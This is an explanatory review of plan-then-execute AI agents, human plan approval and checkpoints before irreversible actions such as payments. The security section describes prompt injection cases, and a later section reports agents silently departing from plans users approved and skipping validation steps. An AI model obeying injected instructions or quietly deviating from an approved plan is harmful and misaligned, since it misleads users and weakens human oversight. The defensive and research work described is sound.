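# Human trust in AI agents' plans and where to place approval before irreversible actions

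## Plans, checkpoints and irreversible actions

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that uses software tools to complete a task over many steps. People use agents to write code, answer email, fill in forms and buy things. Many agents first write a plan and ask a person to approve it. Some of the actions that follow are easy to undo, but a payment, a deleted file or a sent message may be permanent. Researchers who study plan approval ask how well people judge what an agent proposes, and when their judgement can still prevent a loss.

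Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book her a trip. The agent searches for flights, chooses one, enters her details, selects extras such as a checked bag, and pays a non-refundable fare of $2,000. Each use of a tool is an action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) counts actions the same way in a study of 248 people who worked with agents on everyday tasks such as flight booking and card payments. In practice, a step like entering details may take a dozen actions, but this example counts each of the five steps as one. The plan is the list of these steps, written before the agent begins. A plan-then-execute agent writes the whole plan and then carries it out. A step-by-step agent chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one, so it has no list for anyone to approve.

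### Four places to check

A checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops until a person or an automatic reviewer lets it continue. The earliest is plan approval, where the traveller accepts, edits or rejects the five lines before anything runs. She may notice that the agent means to book a flight when she wanted a train, or that the plan has no step for comparing refundable fares. At this stage she can fix either without having to undo anything. He and colleagues add that a plan shows people the whole task, which makes it easier to follow the execution and step in later. But the plan contains no flight number or price, because the agent has not searched yet. The step "Choose the best flight" looks the same whether the agent will pick the 9th of the month or the 10th. The agent may also depart from the plan after she has approved it.

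Action prompts are at the other extreme, with the traveller allowing or denying every action. Each prompt shows her the details of the action, such as her surname as the agent typed it or the sum it is about to charge. She can spot a misspelt name at step three, and no payment goes through without her approval. But the booking as a whole is harder to see. A $60 bag and a $40 seat each look reasonable, and neither prompt shows that a slightly more expensive fare included both.

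Prompting at every action also demands a lot of attention, which tends to wear down as similar prompts repeat. Five prompts are bearable, but long agent tasks often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, according to *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's preliminary study, eight people supervised agents on five tasks, including travel planning. One participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

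Alternatively, she can wait and check only the finished result. She then has the most information she will ever have, because the confirmation email shows the date, the name and the total. She can easily spot a wrong date, but it is too late to save the fare. Seven of the eight participants disliked confirming only at the end. One complained that the result was so far from the original intention that the whole run had been a waste of time. A second run would take more time but would fix that problem. Rerunning the trip booking would buy a second ticket without recovering the $2,000 spent on the first.

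The remaining option is for the agent to stop at chosen points along the way. For the trip, it could stop after step two and again just before step five. After step two the traveller can check a specific flight, and if the date is wrong, only that choice has to be repeated. Just before step five the whole booking is filled in, and any remaining mistakes are still easy to correct. With fewer stops, however, the traveller has to review several actions at once, and she can't prevent a permanent action that happens between two stops. If the agent bought the bag at step four in a separate non-refundable transaction, the stop before step five would come too late for the bag. Choosing the points well therefore depends on knowing where the damage can happen.

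Watching the agent live, with a button to interrupt it, is a poor substitute for any of these. Six of the eight participants told Zhou and colleagues that such control left them unsure when to look, and a person who must keep looking has not delegated much. Pauses for missing information can also be mistaken for checkpoints. An agent booking a flight may stop at step five to ask for a card number because it cannot continue without one, but this does not prompt the traveller to check that the flight is right. Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems and found some pauses of this kind but hardly any requests to confirm the work so far.

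### Routine and irreversible actions

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or that is far harder to undo than to do. A routine action changes nothing or is easy to undo. These are the ends of a scale, and the five steps of the trip fall at different points along it. Searching changes nothing, and the choice of flight can be changed with another click. A typo in the traveller's details takes seconds to correct, but by then her passport number has reached the airline's server, and editing the form won't undo that. The extras can be removed at any time before payment. The last step, paying the $2,000, is much harder to undo.

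Buying a ticket with a $150 change fee would fall somewhere in the middle of the scale, and buying a fully refundable one would be close to routine. The agent presses the same button in all three cases, so an action's place on the scale depends on its circumstances as well as its type. This is one reason sorting actions automatically is a problem in its own right.

An agent often makes a mistake at one step and makes it permanent at a later one. Suppose an agent booking a trip picks the wrong date at step two. The date is easy to correct through step four, but once the agent pays, the mistake becomes a $2,000 loss, even if the payment itself is carried out perfectly. A traveller who reads the last prompt as a request to use their card will say yes. It is more useful at that point to check everything the payment will make permanent, including the date.

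### Trust and reliance

Whether a checkpoint works depends on what the person does at it, which is distinct from how she feels about the agent. In *Trust in Automation*, a research review, Lee and See (2004) write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as the attitude that another party, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting a plan or letting a payment through.

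Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. The traveller may doubt the agent but approve the booking because she has a meeting in two minutes, or trust it but retype every field because her name is on the expense claim. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Researchers therefore mostly measure trust and reliance separately, treating trust as a subjective attitude and recording what people do to measure reliance. A design that raises trust scores may leave the number of errors people catch unchanged, or reduce it.

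A small example gives the other terms. The agent drafts 100 trip plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain a fault that would waste the fare. The traveller decides on each:

| | Accepted | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Faulty plans | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Her detection rate, the share of faulty plans that she stops, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Accepting the other 12 is overreliance, and at $2,000 each they cost $24,000. Stopping four sound plans is the opposite error, under-reliance, and takes some of her time. She decides correctly in 84 cases out of 100, but accepting every plan unread would have scored 80. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when most plans are good, so the detection rate is more useful.

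Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. If the traveller gives every one of the 100 plans an 80% chance of being sound, her trust matches the agent's record exactly but doesn't help her find the 20 bad ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Approving plans requires trust that is calibrated case by case, high for sound plans and low for unsound ones. It also helps to trust the agent separately for each function, since it may deserve nearly complete trust to search for flights but less to judge which fare conditions matter.

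### When to act, when to ask, and how much to automate

The choice between acting and asking is older than language models. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated it as a problem of expected utility, the average value of an option weighted by the chance of each outcome. His test case at Microsoft Research was LookOut, a program that read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar with its guesses filled in. Write *p* for the program's estimate of the probability that the user has this goal. There are four outcomes, since the program acts or does not and the user has the goal or does not, and each has a utility *u* between 0 and 1. The expected utility of acting is

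*p* · *u*(act, goal present) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(act, goal absent)

and a matching equation covers not acting. Setting the two equal gives a threshold probability, above which the program should act. Working it through, the threshold equals the loss from acting wrongly, divided by that loss plus the gain from acting rightly. Asking the user adds a third option and splits the threshold in two, one between doing nothing and asking, the other between asking and acting. The utilities also shift with circumstances. An unwanted interruption costs more when the user is deep in other work, so Horvitz counted attention as one of the costs from the start.

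Some invented utilities show what this means for the $2,000 payment:

| | She wants this ticket | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With these values, the agent should do nothing if the probability that she wants the ticket is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and about 94%, and pay without asking above that. Irreversibility enters the calculation only through the table's utility for the wrong action. Raising that utility from 0 to 0.8, as if the agent were opening a page of search results, makes the wrong action nearly harmless and lowers the threshold for acting without asking from about 94% to 50%.

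The "ask first" row assumes that the user will answer correctly. LookOut asked people whether they wanted to schedule a meeting, which they already knew, but the traveller has to notice that the date is wrong. If she catches only 40% of wrong tickets, as in the earlier example, the value of asking when she does not want the ticket falls from 0.85 to 0.34, and the range in which asking is the best option shrinks to between roughly 79% and 87%. Below that range, the agent does better not to buy the ticket. Zhou and colleagues also object that Horvitz's method covers single decisions, whereas an agent's steps depend on one another and the effects of an early error accumulate. A bad guess by LookOut also did little harm compared with a wrong booking, because the user could edit the appointment before saving it.

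Research on automation in aviation and industry studied the same problem from the human side. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms often cause it, because designers set alarms without considering how rare the real event is. A prompt before every harmless search has much the same defect. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which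 functions to automate and to what extent. In this framework, automation can be partial, and its level can differ from one function to the next. The booking agent could search by itself but need approval to pay. The paper also observes that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. A traveller who hands over her booking has to check the agent's work instead, which is a different task and one she may not be good at.

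The user has perhaps two minutes to check the agent's work. She could spend them on the five-line plan, the flight at step two, or the completed form just before payment, or she could spend a few seconds on each prompt. Where would she catch the most mistakes that she couldn't undo later?

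## How plan-then-execute agents work and how well they perform

What the traveller can learn from a plan depends on how the agent uses it after she approves it. Plan-then-execute agents have a planner, which writes the steps, and an executor, which turns each step into actions. Many also have a replanner, which rewrites the remaining steps as results come in. One language model can do all three jobs under different instructions, or each job can have its own model. He et al. used this design in their user study.

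### From a step to an action

The planner uses the user's request and a description of the available tools to write the five-step plan for the trip. The executor turns the first step, the search, into an executable call to the flight-search tool, with the origin, destination and date as parameters. The tool returns a list of flights, and the executor moves on to the next step.

Planners use placeholders for values they do not know yet, such as the price at step five. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote "$0" wherever a later call needed the first call's result, and a program filled in the value once it arrived.

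Executors differ in how much they decide for themselves. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building such systems, describes executors ranging from a simple loop that calls a predefined function for each step to a complete step-by-step agent that receives one step of the plan as its goal. Between these is an executor that uses a small model to pick the tool and its parameters. If the executor is a simple loop, the traveller who accepts the plan has accepted the actions themselves, except for the values that will fill the placeholders. If it is a complete agent, she has accepted only five goals, and the agent will choose the actions for each.

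The replanner changes the plan itself. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the planner receives the current web page after every action, together with the earlier plans and actions, and writes a new plan for what is left. The paper's example is a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The first plan can only contain a step such as "Identify the top contributor and follow them". Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the next plan can include the person's name. In the same way, a replanned trip would name the flight after step two, which makes the new plan more useful to the traveller, although she approved only the first one.

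A step-by-step agent needs no separate planner. Most such agents follow a pattern known as ReAct, short for reasoning and acting: the model writes some reasoning, makes a tool call, reads the result and goes round again. Otani and colleagues put both designs in the same notation. Write *q* for the request, *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the actions, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on for their results, and π for the model. A step-by-step agent chooses its action number *t* from

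π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁)

A planner produces the whole sequence of actions from the request alone (π(*q*)). If it replans after step *k*, it also uses the actions and observations so far (π(*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₖ, *o*ₖ)), as a step-by-step agent would at that point. The two designs can therefore use the same information, but they differ in how often the model reads it.

A ReAct agent rereads its instructions and all earlier results on every call, which is expensive because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). Guerin and Guerin (2026) calculate the total in *KAIJU*. If the instructions take *c* tokens and each result adds *k*, call number *i* sends *c* + *ik* tokens, so *n* calls send *nc* + *kn*(*n* + 1)/2, which grows with the square of *n*. For results of about 1,000 tokens each, they estimate 63,000 tokens for a task of 7 calls and 250,000 for one of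 18.

### Stale plans and drifting agents

Suppose the traveller wants a direct flight and the search finds none. A step-by-step agent can then look for connections or ask her what to do. With a fixed plan, the executor moves on to "Choose the best flight" and either fails or picks something she would not have chosen. A plan can also become outdated without any visible failure. For example, the fare may rise from $2,000 to $2,600 while the agent fills in the form, but the plan still tells it to pay.

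*AEROS* (2026) tests replanning on a robot task in which one operation fails 30% of the time. An agent that planned once succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, and an agent that replanned after every step succeeded in all 100. The first result follows almost directly from the test's design, since a plan with no way to repair a failed operation should fail about 30% of the time. The second is more informative because the replanning agent needed only 0.7 more steps on average. *PilotRL* (2025) varies how often the agent updates its plan, using one of Meta's small open Llama models in a simulated world called BabyAI. Updating the plan every five steps rather than after every step cut the success rate by about 15%. It also made the runs longer, since the agent spent more time in dead ends.

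Step-by-step agents adapt sooner, but they have only a growing history to keep them on task. Erdogan and colleagues describe agents that lose track of what they have done and what remains. An agent booking the trip might read twenty pages of fares and baggage rules, then pay for a flight that exceeds the traveller's budget.

Agents can also get stuck repeating a call with identical parameters. Otani and colleagues found that with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, step-by-step agents did this on 45.5% of a set of multi-part questions about Wikipedia, and planning agents on 5.9%. When the researchers restricted the search tool to a single document, the figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. They suspect that having to rewrite the whole remaining plan leads the model to change its approach instead of retrying. But with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, both figures were 0.6% under the normal search settings, so the problem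 depends at least partly on the model.

### From Plan-and-Solve to Plan-and-Act

The early designs date from 2023. One of them, Plan-and-Solve, prompted a model to write a plan before solving a problem, without using any tools. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, retested it with older models on tasks such as stacking blocks and routing parcels. Their version first asked for 4 to 10 subgoals and then for the full list of actions. GPT-4o solved 75% of the 40 solvable tasks this way, compared with 57.5% when it had to list the actions straight away, and Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 45% to 65%. Of the two smaller models, one gained 5 percentage points and the other lost 2.5. With so few tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

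*ReWOO* (2023) applied planning to tool use. *Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024) describes its three parts: a planner that writes a full set of linked steps before any tool responds, a worker that calls the tools and collects evidence, and a solver that turns the plans and evidence into an answer. The model doesn't have to reprocess everything after each call. ReWOO outperformed step-by-step systems on public language benchmarks while using far fewer tokens, and it still performed fairly well when tools failed.

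*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) replaced the list of steps with a graph of which calls depend on which, so independent calls could run at the same time. For example, an agent could search three airlines at once and compare fares when all three had replied. Guerin and Guerin cite a reported speed of up to 3.7 times that of a ReAct agent that makes one call at a time. Many current ReAct agents can also make several calls per turn, which reduces that advantage. LLMCompiler, the paper's system, checked the results only after the whole graph had run, and planned again if they fell short. That is fine for searches, but if the graph includes a payment, the agent will have made it before the check.

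Erdogan and colleagues argued that these designs were limited by the plans themselves, because model developers had not trained their models to write plans for long tasks on particular websites. They had a larger model work backwards from successful runs to the plans that fitted them, generated 15,000 more plans from those examples, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They tested it on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map service. The share of tasks completed was:

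| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReAct) | 9.85% | 36.97% |
| Untrained | 14.21% | 23.63% |
| Trained, fixed plan | 29.63% | 43.63% |
| Trained, replans after every action | 44.24% | 53.94% |

Adding written reasoning before each plan and action raised the best figure to 57.58%. Bad plans can hurt performance, as the second row shows: the trained executor did much worse with an untrained planner than with no planner at all. Good plans made up for a weak executor, since an untrained executor with the replanning planner completed more tasks than a trained executor alone.

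The last row somewhat overstates the effect of replanning, because Erdogan and colleagues also gave that planner extra training examples. They acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest letting the executor decide when it needs a new plan.

### Which tasks suit a plan

The 2026 comparisons differ on which design completes more tasks. Much of the difference seems to come from how much information is available to the planner before it starts.

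Otani and colleagues tested planning and step-by-step agents on questions answered from databases and Wikipedia, using four models. The planning agents replanned only when a call failed. In 17 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, the two designs were within 4 percentage points of each other in accuracy. Planning won by a large margin in two of the other pairings, both with Gemini 3 Flash, and the step-by-step agent won by 10 points in the third, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Step-by-step agents typically used two to three times as many input tokens as planning agents.

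This is good evidence that an agent can look things up without reconsidering after every call, but weaker evidence that it can make bookings that way. A call counted as a failure when it returned no valid result, but a search for the wrong date would return valid flights and so would not trigger replanning. The tasks also involved only reading, so a bad call wasted only tokens.

In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a single action that broke the rules ended the run, much as an irreversible mistake might. The best agent that wrote a complete plan in advance was GPT-4o with a prompt to reason first, which solved 77.5% of solvable tasks. The best step-by-step agent used the same model and solved 40%. Step-by-step runs also cost more, averaging $0.031 compared with $0.007 for runs planned in advance.

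The step-by-step agents could inspect the situation at any time, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. They could also have written a complete plan first and then carried it out, and every successful plan in the study would have fitted within their budget of calls. The researchers conclude that the shortfall comes from the agents, not the tasks. However, the tasks suited planning because their descriptions gave every rule and the full starting situation, leaving nothing to discover. The researchers accept that a test that only reported invalid actions would be easier for step-by-step agents. They also chose older models without built-in reasoning.

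Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, used newer models and tasks in which a later call often needs a value that only an earlier one can supply. They compared a plain ReAct agent with one that followed a plan, and with one whose plan a second model had checked. The checker looked at whether the tools existed, whether the parameters fitted and whether each step's conditions would hold, and sent faulty plans back for revision. These are the results on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use over several turns:

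| Model | Measure | No plan | Plan | Checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed | 61% | 94% | 94% |
| | Runs with no invalid call | 69% | 47% | 94% |
| GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed | 52% | 93% | 96% |
| | Runs with no invalid call | 62% | 35% | 96% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Tasks completed | 27% | 74% | 79% |
| | Runs with no invalid call | 37% | 5% | 88% |

Plans sharply raised the completion rate but also made the agent more likely to attempt an invalid call along the way. For example, the agent may try to delete a contact before looking up its identifier. The tool rejects the call, the agent looks up the identifier, and the task still succeeds. Of Llama 4's 148 successes with an unchecked plan, 138 came after at least one invalid call. A rejected call does little harm by itself, but counting invalid calls misses valid calls that do the wrong thing, such as deleting a different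 contact. A checked plan could still contain a call like that.

The advantage mostly disappeared on 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, where a simulated customer replies as the agent works. GPT-5.4 did best with an unchecked plan, completing 51% of tasks, but the ReAct agent had the most runs free of invalid calls, at 95%. With Llama 4, three of the four methods in the study tied at 18%. Having GPT-5.4 check the plan changed the share of fully valid runs by less than one percentage point and added almost three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suspect that the customer's replies and the changing records made the plans out of date, but they did not test this separately.

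Travel falls between these cases. *MobilityBench* (2026) compares the two designs on 7,098 route-planning queries with eleven models. ReAct agents gave acceptable answers more often with seven of the models, and plan-then-execute agents did with the other four. On average, ReAct agents were slightly ahead, at 64.3% to 62.6%, but used 35% more input tokens. Plan-then-execute agents did best on routes with stated preferences, such as avoiding tolls or passing through a given place, where the planner has the constraints from the start.

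So a fixed plan suits work whose rules and constraints are in the request or the tool descriptions, and replanning suits work where the next step depends on what a page or a customer's reply contains. The traveller's booking involves both kinds of work. Searching for and choosing a flight depend on what is available that day, while entering details, adding a bag and paying follow almost the same order on every airline's site. An agent could replan freely during the first two steps and then commit to a fixed plan for the rest, which would also give her a more specific plan to approve.

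Whether planning saves time depends mostly on the size of the task. Guerin and Guerin timed their own planning system against a ReAct agent, both using GPT-4.1, on ten queries at each level of difficulty. On simple queries, the fastest of the planning system's three modes took 3.9 seconds and the ReAct agent took 3.6, because writing a plan takes time. On complex queries, the same mode took 9.5 seconds and the ReAct agent took 28.9, but the planning system's slowest mode took 33.5. The planning system also used a smaller, faster model for its intermediate checks, so the gain in speed did not come from planning alone. In a separate test of 127 research questions, one of the two slower modes answered 15.7% correctly and the ReAct agent 12.6%, a difference of about four questions.

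Guerin and Guerin also see an advantage in their system not stopping to ask the user questions. In one test, the ReAct agent found that a software package was missing and asked the user whether to install it. The planning system had no way to ask, so it tried other methods and finished the calculation in 31.7 seconds. Not asking is convenient for a calculation about planets, but when a booking agent finds that the first-choice fare has gone, the traveller needs to decide what to do next.

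In some tests, a plan makes less difference for stronger models, but the pattern is not consistent. On the function-calling tasks, a plan added 47 points for Llama 4, 41 for GPT-4.1 and 33 for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three. *MobilityBench* shows a similar pattern within the Qwen3 family, where the smallest model did better with a plan and the three larger ones did better without. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.6 points higher with a plan, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.3 points higher without one. GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these comparisons, and developers have since released stronger ones.

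### Fixed plans as a defence

Security is a separate reason to fix the plan early. An agent reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and any of them may contain instructions meant for the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, a page of hotel reviews might include an instruction to email the traveller's passport number to a stranger. A step-by-step agent chooses its next action after reading that instruction, so the instruction can affect the choice. If the agent fixed its plan before opening the page, and the plan has no step for sending email, the instruction cannot add one.

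Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to write an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a third call, but it can change the body of the email. The plan also doesn't protect against malicious text in the user's own request, which may have been pasted from a website. In the trip example, a dishonest listing could still lead the agent to choose an overpriced flight, and the payment would then go through as planned. The traveller would need to see the flight and the price to stop it.

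Replanning weakens the defence, because the page can influence a replanner that reads it. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, therefore separates planning from reading. One model, which never sees outside content, writes the plan as a program. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the system runs the program in a restricted form of Python, labels inputs by their origin, and applies security policies as each call runs. A policy could, for example, block an email to an address that came from a web page.

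Fixing the plan in advance makes an agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that agents built on their patterns cannot solve arbitrary tasks, and they present this as a deliberate trade-off. Guerin and Guerin cite a 77% task completion rate for CaMeL, with provable guarantees, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. The loss could be larger elsewhere, because AgentDojo is an easy test for a fixed plan. Only 20 of its 97 user tasks depend on data the agent reads along the way (*Trident*, 2026), so a system that failed all 20 could still complete 79%.

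Defences that depend on an initial plan reduce task completion more on harder tests. *AgentDyn* (2026) has 60 shopping, programming and everyday tasks that all require the agent to plan as it goes. It reports severe drops in completed tasks for CaMeL and other such defences. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives examples of why. An agent with a strict plan to fetch sales figures from a billing service can repeat the same failing call and never finish. An agent that has to fix failing software tests cannot know what to change until it has read the error log.

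One way to keep the guarantee is to write a plan with branches for whatever might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner never sees the screen, so its plan includes branches for cookie banners, missing buttons and failed clicks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and improved smaller open models by up to 19%. Attackers could still steer it down the wrong branch. In one attack, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to click through to a malicious site, using a step the planner had written for real cookie notices.

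Tracking the origin of data can also save the user some interruptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) compares a basic agent that does no such tracking with agents that track data and ask for human approval only when a call breaks a data-flow policy. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, the basic agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many approvals as the tracking agents, which completed the same share of tasks.

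The branching plans, however, are poorly suited to plan approval. The ones Foerster and colleagues generated averaged 213 lines of code, with about 40 branches and 41 tool calls, and roughly half of each plan never ran. A traveller who can check a five-line plan in a few seconds is unlikely to read 213 lines, and even if she did, she would not know which half the agent would use.

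## Whether agents do what their plans say

Approving a plan controls the outcome only if the agent follows it. The traveller may approve a plan to compare refundable fares before booking, but if the agent skips the comparison, her approval achieves nothing. She may never find out, because the confirmation email looks the same either way.

### The plan as a stand-in for the work

Some experienced users assume that an agent's work matches its plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. When checking finished work, several developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done and judged the code by how good the plan looked. Reading a plan takes much less effort than reading code. One developer, who looked at the plan and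 the end result, said, "I don't care what it does in between."

Another developer had learned that an agent may make an important technical decision and forget it hours later. This developer responded by planning in more detail, down to tasks that the model could "blindly follow". The developers rarely watched their agents work, so they were unlikely to notice a departure from the plan as it happened.

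The interviews show that some skilled people make this assumption, but not how common it is. The paper identifies five developers who relied on plans in this way, and one of the others read and approved every line of code. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and most gave their agents small tasks, where departing from the plan does less harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the habit as a necessary adaptation to more output than anyone can read. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more worried. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they cite the habit, along with the belief that code is correct if it passes its tests, as evidence that people are becoming less able to oversee agents. The habit's risk depends on how often agents keep to their plans.

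### Measuring compliance

The largest test so far is *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model search, edit and test code. Each task was a real bug report from GitHub. SWE-agent's standard instructions include a plan, but nothing forces the model to follow it. The plan has four phases: find the relevant code (navigation), write a test that triggers the bug (reproduction), edit the code (patch) and test the edit (validation).

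The researchers wrote software that assigns each action to a phase. To check it, two of them labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the software's and with each other. The researchers then scored each run on three measures. In these measures, *P* is the set of phases in the plan, *S* is the set of phases that occur in the run, and |*P*| is the number of phases in *P*.

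Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur at all:

|*P* ∩ *S*| / |*P*|

Order compliance is the share of planned phases that first occur in the right order. List the position at which each phase first appears, in the order of the plan, and let *L* be the length of the longest increasing sequence that remains after deleting any numbers that are out of place:

*L* / |*P*|

Phase fidelity falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan does not include:

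|*P*| / |*P* ∪ *S*|

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a low score on one measure noticeably lowers it even when the other two are high.

In one run, the agent tried to reproduce the bug before finding the relevant code. Navigation, reproduction, patch and validation first appeared at positions 5, 1, 8 and 10. Removing the 5 leaves 1, 8 and 10 in increasing order, so *L* is 3 and the order score is 3/4. All four phases occurred. If no others did, the phase and fidelity scores are both 1, and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91. An agent that went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it without validating it would score 0.5 for phases, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall.

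These scores depend on which kinds of steps an agent takes and in what order, but not on the consequences. Suppose the booking agent completes all five planned steps in order but also checks the weather in Lisbon. It has added one kind of work to a plan of five, so its fidelity is 5/6 and its overall score is 0.94. If it emails the traveller's passport number to a stranger instead of checking the weather, the score is still 0.94. If it books a flight for the wrong date but otherwise keeps to the plan, it scores a perfect 1, because any flight satisfies the step of choosing one.

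### What happened when the plan changed

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model. Each model ran under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase missing, two with an extra phase, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. The main benchmark was 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

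The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but often also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan did not mention. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least overall.

All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with none. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones. DeepSeek-V3 did too, but the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs, though not significantly so (*p* = 0.285). The likely reason is that it skipped reproduction on easy bugs, where the bug report already showed what was wrong, and followed the plan more closely on hard ones, which it was more likely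 to fail. A low compliance score can therefore mean that the task was easy.

A plan can also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely. DeepSeek-R1 followed its plan least closely, yet its performance fell the most when the researchers removed the plan. Without one, both DeepSeek models tended to find some code, patch it and stop.

Incomplete plans did more harm than no plan. GPT-5 mini's performance fell slightly without a plan, but much more with a plan that left out only validation. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini also reproduced bugs less consistently with a plan that omitted reproduction than with no plan. Leaving out a step apparently discouraged the models from taking it on their own. If the same holds for bookings, when a traveller approves a plan with no step for checking the date, the agent may be less likely to check it than if it had no plan.

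The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is harder to interpret. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote malformed tool calls on 349 bugs, and many of those runs ended early. But it did the same on 413 bugs when the plan only added a summary of the changes at the end. These failures may have been due more to unfamiliar instructions than to the quality of the plan.

Adding sensible steps to the plan did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when instructed to run the existing tests first, probably because the long test output distracted it from finding the bug. When the plan called for patching the bug before reproducing it, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway.

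Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. The reminders seem to stop the plan from getting lost in the growing history of the run. Developers interviewed for *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) described a similar practice of keeping the plan visible throughout the run, because agents were "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose bugs the models are less likely to have seen in training. The DeepSeek models in particular kept searching and patching without reaching validation, so they skipped the final check on the tasks that needed it most. This result rests on only 31 bugs because the researchers excluded those that no model could fix.

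The study is a limited guide to the traveller's case. Its plan was a general routine from the makers of SWE-agent, whereas she approves a plan for one particular trip. Its four models also all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

### Evidence from newer agents

Newer models still depart from plans that people have approved. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), which used Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 of the 51 requests that developers had worked into their approved plans did not reach the final result.

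Some users also complain that agents depart from plans they approved. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find and sort 6,623 failures that people described on Reddit between January 2025 and June 2026. In 11.5% of them, the agent departed from an agreed or expected course. One user complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

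A broader group of complaints, which also includes ignored instructions, fell from 31% of the total to 21% over the period. Better models may explain some of the fall, but complaints about agents that keep running without making progress also grew, which alone would shrink the share of everything else. Reddit posts are also a poor guide to how often something happens. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, the failures most of them had encountered differed from those most common in forum posts.

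### Catching departures during the run

People rarely watch an agent work, but a program can monitor each action. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor built on top of SWE-agent that checks each proposed action before it runs. The check uses fixed rules, so it needs no language model and takes a few milliseconds.

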